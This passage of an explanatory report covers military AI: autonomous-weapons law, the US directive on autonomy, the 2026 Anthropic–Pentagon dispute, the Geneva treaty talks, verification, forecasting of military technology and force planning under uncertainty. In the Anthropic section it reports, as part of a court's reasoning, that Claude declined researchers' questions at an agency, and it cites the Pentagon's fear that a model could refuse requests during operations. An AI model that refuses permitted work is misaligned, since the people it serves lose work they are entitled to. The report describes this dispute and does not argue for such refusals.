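None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each target. Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The Red Cross argues that the law requires people to make these judgments and that some weapons would prevent them from doing so.

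Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander launches 50 drones, each with a 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The chance that at least one will do so is 64%. If the whole launch is one attack, the commander can weigh the total risk beforehand. If each dive is a separate attack, the law requires a judgment before each dive, when the commander may have no link to the drone.

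Lawyers are getting less time for legal reviews, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September says lawyers should complete these reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

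### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is much looser than requiring a human in the loop. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target might meet the standard without seeing the particular truck that a drone attacks.

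The directive does impose some firm requirements. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link to its operator can't request input, so it would have to stop.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development begins, and from a similar group of three before troops receive them. The directive appears to treat some familiar examples as follows.

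| Weapon or software | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends people against incoming objects |
| Drone that homes on a truck its pilot picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches a road for trucks | Yes | The software selects the target |
| The same drone with a substantially different set of targets | Yes, again | The earlier approval doesn't cover the change |
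| Software that proposes targets to a staff | Probably outside the directive | It isn't a weapon |

The last row shows a large gap. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so its tests and senior reviews would probably not have applied to the software that listed the Minab school, although the law of armed conflict did. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the American definitions instead of replacing them.

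### What changed in 2026

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported in June that a new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says that people currently initiate actions, with a human in the loop, but that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

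A chapter about the future doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the law, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

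The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed by the end of September. It remains unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and so whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will stay in the directive.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct what they do. It prohibits companies from having the ability to disable a military AI system, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly violates these policies, agencies must end their contracts with it unless they grant a waiver of up to one year.

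Britain may be considering a similar change. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* has a single line, citing the Financial Times, that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This is weak evidence of a policy change, because it gives no detail on whether ministers had decided anything or whether a person would still approve each attack. British policy has in any case allowed some room for this since 2022, when the defence ministry called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets.

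### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict military AI through their contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

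The Pentagon says it has no wish to break the law, but the law permits some of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that today's AI isn't reliable enough for them. He also pointed out in February 2026 that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of almost anyone's life.

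In February Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop its limits. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to limit a military operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on. The Pentagon also fears that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. A democratic argument also supports its position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management.

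Anthropic can reply that it knows its product's weaknesses and that a customer who dislikes its terms can buy from someone else. The designation goes further than switching suppliers, because it also stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed, which somewhat weakens its claim of an urgent danger, although replacing software during a war would also have carried risks.

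Two courts have ruled differently on the government's two designations of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The law in the Washington case, unlike the one in San Francisco, did not require a hostile motive.

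Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had fixed the refusals. The judges thought it was enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, both of which are true of nearly every AI supplier. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the court found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy, and excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand.

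Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

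Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a claim no court has confirmed. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might not afford to refuse as Anthropic did.

Other laboratories accepted the Pentagon's standard. xAI reportedly agreed in February to all lawful uses on classified networks. OpenAI made an agreement a few days later and published part of it. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, but the Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later would not change the contract. OpenAI's limit is still weaker than the one Anthropic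 wanted, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires human judgment but not approval of each target.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Most states want international rules on autonomous weapons. States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

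The Red Cross proposes that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target people. States would restrict all others, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by requiring that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

Under this proposal a navy could keep its Phalanx guns, but an army couldn't use a quadcopter that finds and attacks soldiers by itself. A drone that searches for propane tanks in a city wouldn't fall under the ban on targeting people but could break the limits on area. Armies would find the supervision requirement hardest to accept, since nobody can supervise a drone after jamming has cut its link.

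Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the convention's review conference in November 2026 to begin negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That vote may overstate support for a strict treaty, because such resolutions aren't binding and the instrument could be voluntary.

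The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years, and the experts who draft it will recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Because the instrument requires consensus, any state that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one in 2028.

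Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though it helped to make landmines less acceptable. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members would face the same pressure to leave, and they might lose a war against a state that hadn't signed.

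### Could anyone verify a treaty?

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Inspectors who counted the drones at a base would therefore learn little about how many were autonomous. They could read the code instead, but governments won't show rivals how their weapons recognise targets, and an army could install different code after the inspectors left.

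Wreckage sometimes provides evidence of how a drone was guided. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell that no pilot had guided the drone because it had no antennas and its computer was unencrypted. But a state that wanted to hide a violation could add an antenna and encrypt the computer.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces record how a person controlled each attack and give inspectors a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. If inspectors later questioned a strike, the force would produce the record for them to check against the hash. This would expose a record altered after inspectors received the hash, but not one that was false from the start or a strike that the force never recorded.

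States have kept some agreements without inspections. The ban on blinding lasers has no verification system, and no army is known to have used them widely, but these lasers offer little that a rifle doesn't. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which also lacked inspections, and then secretly built a huge programme. Autonomous weapons would be more tempting to hide than blinding lasers, because a side that broke the rules could keep attacking when jamming cut its weapons off from their operators, while a side that obeyed them could not.

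The United States and China have begun to discuss smaller steps. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. The channel avoids the hardest part of verification because it doesn't require inspections. If a Chinese drone boat fired on an American ship by mistake, Beijing could say so within minutes. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it, since an attacker could send the same message to delay a response.

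## How well can planners foresee military AI decades ahead?

Governments may agree on rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, but some of the submarines and fighters they are buying now will still be in service in the 2080s, so the people who design this equipment have to guess what AI will be able to do decades from now. Past forecasters were fairly good at predicting which technologies would exist 20 years later. They were worse at predicting when those technologies would arrive, and worst at predicting how armed forces would use them.

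### How long military equipment lasts

| | Early milestone | First service | Planned life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-class submarine | US Navy's top priority from 2013 | Delivery in 2028 or 2029 | 42 years per boat |
| F-35 fighter | Requirement approved in April 2000 | July 2015 | Fleet flies until 2088 |
| LUCAS attack drone | Shown to the press in July 2025 | Combat in February 2026 | One flight per drone |

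The Navy wants 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). 19FortyFive reports that the builder promises to deliver the first in 2028, while the Navy's budget still lists March 2029 for the first and April 2030 for the second. If one more arrived each year after that, the twelfth would enter service in 2040 and retire in 2082.

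The F-35's retirement date has been hard to predict. The Pentagon cut each jet's annual flying from 300 hours to 250, which moved the fleet's retirement from 2064 to 2070, according to programme figures for 2015 reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2024 the date was 2088, according to Defense News (2024), so it had moved 24 years in about a decade. The Pentagon operates over 800 F-35s and plans to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Nearly four fifths of the programme's $2 trillion cost is for keeping the aircraft flying, so a decision to buy them also commits future budgets.

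LUCAS, a cheap one-way drone, went into combat eight months after its unveiling, according to The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026). Those eight months exclude the time spent designing it, and its makers had a head start because they copied Iran's Shahed.

Leading AI models change faster than submarines or fighters. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by the end of that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Astra on an index compiled by the research company Artificial Analysis. If a new generation arrived every 13 months, a Columbia-class submarine would serve through about 39 generations. The Navy can install new software in an old submarine, but if crews became unnecessary, it couldn't easily convert their living space to hold weapons.

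### How good were the forecasts for 2020?

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had successfully tested such a system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally.

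The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber operations and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 showed a similar pattern. About 80% of those on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of the others did.

However, some of the 81 forecasts were very easy. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" counted as much as a forecast that swarms of armed drones would destroy numerous ground targets. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are a sound basis for funding research.

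Forecasts do much worse when they also have to get the date right. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead met that standard. The two studies used different forecasts, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap between Fye's 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%.

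Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, and they consider this omission the most serious limitation of their work. If 62 of 81 forecasts came true and 40 other important technologies also appeared, the forecasts would be 77% accurate but would cover only 61% of the important technologies that appeared.

### What one forecaster got wrong

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution wrote one of those five sources. In 2000 he predicted how far 29 types of technology would advance by 2020. A rating of "moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things that were previously impossible. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus and revised ten of the ratings.

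| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The A-minus looks generous. He changed all eight of his "high" ratings, and his original ratings matched his revised list for 19 of the 29 technologies. Rating every technology "moderate" would have matched 24. But that would have missed the revolutions in computer hardware and software, which he did foresee. Those two probably mattered more than the seven technologies, such as chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, that he had been too hopeful about.

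His two largest errors concerned robotics and the weaknesses that computers would create in military equipment. He later raised his rating for robotics from "high" to "revolutionary". The computer weaknesses weren't on his list, but he now thinks they may be the most consequential development of the period. By 2017 the Defense Science Board was saying that almost no major American weapon had computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for.

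O'Hanlon found it hardest to predict how technologies would combine and how armed forces would respond to them. The wars that followed the attacks of September 2001 gave American forces an urgent reason to arm drones. They also put computers into nearly everything they owned without much thought about hackers. O'Hanlon could foresee many of the main weapons of 2020 because laboratories were already working on them in 2000, but he couldn't use that research to predict how the Pentagon would react to a war that hadn't started.

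Wars are hard to foresee even a short time ahead. In *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare*, a RAND study of the next 10 to 15 years, Morgan and Cohen (2020) expected Russia to pursue its aims while drawing as little international criticism as possible. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two years later, and the war sped up the spread of cheap drones. As recently as 2018, O'Hanlon had described drones as important only in niche areas.

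### When do forecasters expect advanced AI?

The dates in today's AI forecasts span more than 20 years, partly because the forecasts are about different things. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project updated their estimates for an "automated coder", an AI that could do all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. Kokotajlo expected one in about 2028 and Lifland in about 2030.

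Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two questions about general AI. "Weakly general AI" must pass tests that include school mathematics and a 1984 video game. The "first general AI system" must pass harder tests and be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's definition of AGI is more demanding on intellectual work but doesn't require a robot.

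| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | An automated coder | About 2028 and 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

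The last date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. An expert who gave that answer and a conditional median of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 could both be right, since the coder only needs to program, while AGI must also match top lawyers, accountants and strategists. Neither definition mentions fighting. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* on a 2025 workshop with Canadian officials. The workshop considered five paths to 2030, from a stall at today's level to AI far more capable than any human, but didn't choose a date.

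### Why progress in software doesn't carry over to the battlefield

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models mainly on software tasks. The measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months. Doubling every four months multiplies the length by 64 in two years.

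In the 1990s, people who expected a military revolution reasoned in a similar way from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to O'Hanlon, they argued that rockets and ground vehicles were starting to improve at a comparable pace. From 2000 to 2015, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a hundredfold. Car engines gained only about a third more power for their size, and large warships still sailed at about 30 knots, as their predecessors did a century ago.

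An AI can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again hundreds of times in a night. Testing a robot that has to cross a muddy field is slower, because each attempt happens in real time and somebody may have to repair the robot after a fall. Simulators help to the extent that they model the mud accurately.

O'Hanlon notes that sensors also run into physical limits, such as the seawater that hides submarines from radar. But progress was fast where the limit was in the electronics. The number of pixels in infrared detectors grew up to 100-fold in 20 years, and small, cheap computers made the revolution in drones possible. AI could likewise transform a machine limited mainly by poor software, while hardly helping one that needs a better battery.

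Combat also requires more reliability than the 50% success rate used in METR's main measure. A machine that completes each step of a ten-step mission half the time finishes about one mission in 1,000. To finish nine in ten, it needs a success rate of about 99% at every step, while an enemy tries to make each step fail.

### Four dates that forecasts run together

A capability can exist for years before it matters in a war. It has to work in the field, an armed force has to buy it in numbers, and people have to learn to use it well.

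| | Maven targeting software | LUCAS drone |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | 2017 | July 2025 or earlier |
| Works in the field | By February 2024, in strikes on Iraq and Syria | December 2025, first launch from a ship |
| Bought in numbers | March 2026, as a program of record | Mass production planned in March 2026 |
| Used well | Disputed, especially since the Minab strike | Unknown |

Naval Aviation News (2026) describes the ship launch. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) shows that large purchases of the drone came after its first use in combat, so an armed force may start learning to use a weapon before it has many of them. Outsiders can't tell how well the drone performed in Iran, because Centcom declined to answer detailed questions from Aerospace America.

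Kott and Perconti's scores mostly measure whether a technology exists and works in tests, and the AI forecasts cover only whether it exists. Suppose everyone agreed that an AI capable of running a headquarters would exist in 2030, and that each of the other three stages would take two to eight years. Armed forces would then use it well between 2036 and 2054. If it first existed in 2050, the range would be 2056 to 2074, still before the F-35's planned retirement.

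War can shorten these delays, and AI might too, by speeding up testing and training. The delays also mean that change would continue even if research stopped. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI frozen at its 2026 level would still transform economies for years as people put it to use.

### Enemies and secrets

Forecasts of military technology, unlike forecasts of batteries, have to account for how an enemy will respond. Some air-to-air missiles now fly about 200 miles, twice the range of the American Phoenix of the 1970s, but O'Hanlon thinks the contest between missiles and aircraft has depended less on range than on sensors and countermeasures. A forecaster could have predicted the range correctly and still been wrong about how many missiles would hit. In Ukraine, a new drone or jamming method often works for less than 12 weeks. At that pace, a 20-year forecast would span more than 80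 rounds of adaptation.

Secrecy can keep forecasters from knowing which weapons already exist. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, was operational in 1983, but the Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until 1988. A careful forecaster relying on public sources in 1985 might have predicted such an aircraft for the 1990s. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that nobody could judge from open sources, so their average doesn't cover the technologies that governments hide best. O'Hanlon points out that people with access to secrets may know more about cyber weaknesses but can't be sure either, because the weaknesses keep changing.

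### Project Meridian

The Pentagon is now attempting its own forecast, Project Meridian, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. They have 120 days to produce a public report, according to IANS's *Elon Musk to co-lead Pentagon study on future of warfare* (2026). MeriTalk gives the deadline as 28 January 2027 and says the study will map the course of future warfare, identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions.

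Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril both have Pentagon contracts (Business Standard, *What Project Meridian, led by Musk and Palmer Luckey, means for US*, 2026). Both men know a great deal about building rockets and drones quickly, but their companies could profit if the report recommends buying more of them. Publishing the report would let outsiders look for that bias, but it would also let China see which weapons the United States considers important and start work on countermeasures.

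In his memo, Hegseth asks which technologies American forces will need, and how to start developing, testing and fielding them. The record suggests that the first question will be easier to answer. The report would be more useful if it gave a probability and a date for each stage, from a working prototype to units that can fight with it, so that readers could later check those forecasts. Kott and Perconti excluded "growing role of information" because it was too vague to score. The goal in Hegseth's memo, "overmatch for the 21st century and beyond", would be no easier to score.

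## How can planners choose forces when forecasts disagree?

A planner who expects advanced AI in 2030 should buy a different force from one who expects it in 2050, and nobody can show which forecast is right. Planning for 2040 as a compromise could produce a force that suits neither date.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this condition deep uncertainty. It exists when experts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, how the important factors interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Planners of military AI disagree about all three: whether adding drones improves the ratio of kills to losses, when advanced AI will arrive, and how much combat power would justify giving up human approval of each attack.

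### Three forces in three futures

Suppose a government can afford only one of three forces. Its analysts score each force out of 100 on how well it would do its job if military AI improves slowly, steadily or fast. The number in brackets is the force's regret, the gap between its score and the best score in that future.

| Force | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 80 (0) | 60 (10) | 30 (60) | 60 |
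| Mixed | 70 (10) | 70 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Autonomous | 40 (40) | 70 (0) | 90 (0) | 40 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose the mixed force, and wouldn't need to put a probability on any of the futures. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule and, according to Lempert and colleagues, saw it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities.

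A planner willing to assign probabilities to the three futures can compare expected scores instead. The autonomous and mixed forces tie in the steady future. The autonomous force scores 30 points less than the mixed force in the slow future and 30 more in the fast one, so its expected score is higher only if the fast future is likelier than the slow one. The crewed force beats the mixed force only if the chance of the slow future exceeds the chance of the steady one plus three times the chance of the fast one. For example, if the chances of the slow, steady and fast futures are 70%, 20% and 10%, the crewed force has an expected score of 71 and the mixed force 69.

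This makes the disagreement between forecasters much easier to settle. Planners can choose between the mixed and autonomous forces if forecasters agree on whether fast progress is more likely than slow, even if they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

Savage's rule can give odd results because it gives a future with a 1% chance as much weight as one with a 90% chance, and because its choice depends on which other options are on the list. If someone added a poor fourth force that scored 100 in the fast future and zero in the others, the mixed force's largest regret would rise to 40, tying it with the autonomous force.

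### Where the options and scores come from

Defence planners used to design a force for one scenario, such as an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, and hope that it would cope with others. The RAND analyst Paul Davis describes an alternative, capabilities-based planning, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). With this method, planners look for capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces them to choose. They can still consider particular enemies. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) attributes the older method's failings more to its reliance on single scenarios than to its use of threats.

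Davis starts with a list of possible conflicts, 15 in his illustration, and picks out difficult missions they share. One is halting an invading army within 100 kilometres, using only aircraft and missiles. Analysts test each force on that mission while varying the circumstances. If the enemy advances 35 kilometres a day and its air defences hold off the defender's aircraft for one day, it will have covered 35 kilometres before the attacks begin. If it advances 70 kilometres a day and its air defences last five days, it will have covered 350 kilometres, and extra aircraft can't meet the goal. The planner should then look for ways to get past the air defences sooner or slow the enemy down.

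The planners then compare options by cost. In Davis's hypothetical scorecard, a package of small bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters both score 6.2 out of 10 overall, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million. He expects the bombs to rank high even if many of the assumptions change. When forecasts disagree, it makes sense to start with purchases that hold up this well.

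This kind of planning needs models simple enough to run many times. In *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (2016), Davis later urged the Pentagon to rely more on simple models and human war games. The method is weakest when planners compare different missions. Davis says there is no rigorous way to trade one against another, so senior leaders have to use their judgment. A list of missions drawn up today may also leave out some that only advanced AI would make possible.

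### Finding the assumption that could sink the plan

A force can pass every test and still fail because its planners took something for granted. While helping the US Army think 30 years ahead, Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed a way to check an existing plan, which they describe in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993).

Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and mark those that could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show the assumption weakening. They also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The mixed force, for instance, depends on crewed jets staying in touch with uncrewed ones. Repeated loss of contact in exercises would be a signpost. Fitting better radios would be a shaping action, and developing software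 that lets the uncrewed jets finish the mission alone would be a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, eight of them unstated. To find out which were vulnerable, they asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions revealed what the experts thought might change, and four assumptions looked vulnerable, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would remain effective.

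According to the same report, planners can delay an action if they expect enough warning to complete it, or if they can complete it quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider starting now. For example, a software change that takes three months can usually wait, but a munitions factory that takes four years to build can't wait for a signpost that gives two years' warning.

Planners can never be sure they have found every assumption, and it is hard to prove that the method works. Dewar and colleagues' most striking example comes from Peter Schwartz, a former planner at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform off Norway that would pay only if prices stayed high. Its planners realised that reform in the Soviet Union could bring cheap Soviet gas to Europe, so they watched for reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also tried to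 cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves at half the earlier price. This is one success, described by an insider, and companies that hedged against something that never happened are less likely to report it.

### Testing the choice against many futures

Three futures are too few to represent everything that could go wrong, so robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues propose, uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of them. Planners specify the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways these might interact and the measures of success. They then propose a strategy, and the computer searches for plausible futures where the strategy does badly. The planners revise the strategy, or decide to accept the risk, and search again. They want a strategy that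 does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is seldom the best.

A military version might vary the date advanced AI arrives, the price of a drone, the share of time that radio links work and three other factors. Ten values for each of these six factors would produce a million possible futures.

Lempert and colleagues tested the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tried was robust. The most promising policy was to set ten-year environmental goals and adjust the measures every year, with a limit on cost.

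The method fails if the futures aren't varied enough. Lempert and colleagues therefore think including some impossible futures does less harm than leaving out an important one. The three futures in the example differ only in how fast AI improves. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also varied how well people can control AI and how many developers are close to the lead. Planners could, for example, test the choice of a mixed force by adding a future in which AI improves fast but can't be trusted in battle.

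| Change to the example | Crewed: largest regret | Mixed: largest regret | Autonomous: largest regret | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 40 | Mixed |
| In the fast future, the mixed force scores 50 instead of 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| Enemy decoys cut the fast scores to 50 for the mixed force and 60 for the autonomous one | 30 | 10 | 40 | Mixed |
| Enemy jamming splits the mixed force and cuts its fast score to 45 | 60 | 45 | 40 | Autonomous |
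| A fourth future, fast but unreliable AI, with scores of 60, 50 and 10 | 60 | 30 | 50 | Mixed |

The scores are doubtful. The mixed force's largest regret is ten points smaller than the autonomous force's, so errors of just over 2.5 points in each of four scores would reverse their order if all four errors went the wrong way. Nobody can predict how a force would perform in 2045 that precisely. The mixed force scores higher than the crewed one in every row of the table, so the case against an all-crewed force is stronger than the case for choosing the mixed force over the autonomous one.

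An enemy can also watch what a government buys and respond. Decoys hurt the autonomous force most, which makes the mixed force look better, while jamming the link between crewed and uncrewed aircraft makes the mixed force look worse. Planners should therefore give an opposing team the details of each force and let it choose its countermeasures before anyone scores the forces.

### Keeping the ability to change course

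In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues published a method for planning such changes in advance, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. They used it for managing water in the Rhine delta. Planners work out what conditions, such as a certain rise in sea level, would stop each measure from meeting its goals. They then estimate when those conditions would be reached in different scenarios, which gives the measure's "sell-by date" in each. Next, they draw a map, similar to a metro map, showing which measures can follow which. They choose a route and prepare each switch before the current measure expires.

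A navy could do the same for its crewed destroyers. The destroyers alone might be enough until an enemy could launch 200 drones at once, and with robot escorts they might be enough until it could launch 1,000. The map would show that destroyers need space and electrical power to control the escorts, so the navy would have to include both in the ships it is designing now or lose the option of adding escorts later.

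The method works best when change is gradual and planners can observe it, as with sea levels, which rise by a few millimetres a year. It works less well for an enemy's drone force, because the enemy can conceal how many drones it has, and a software update could suddenly double the number it can control.

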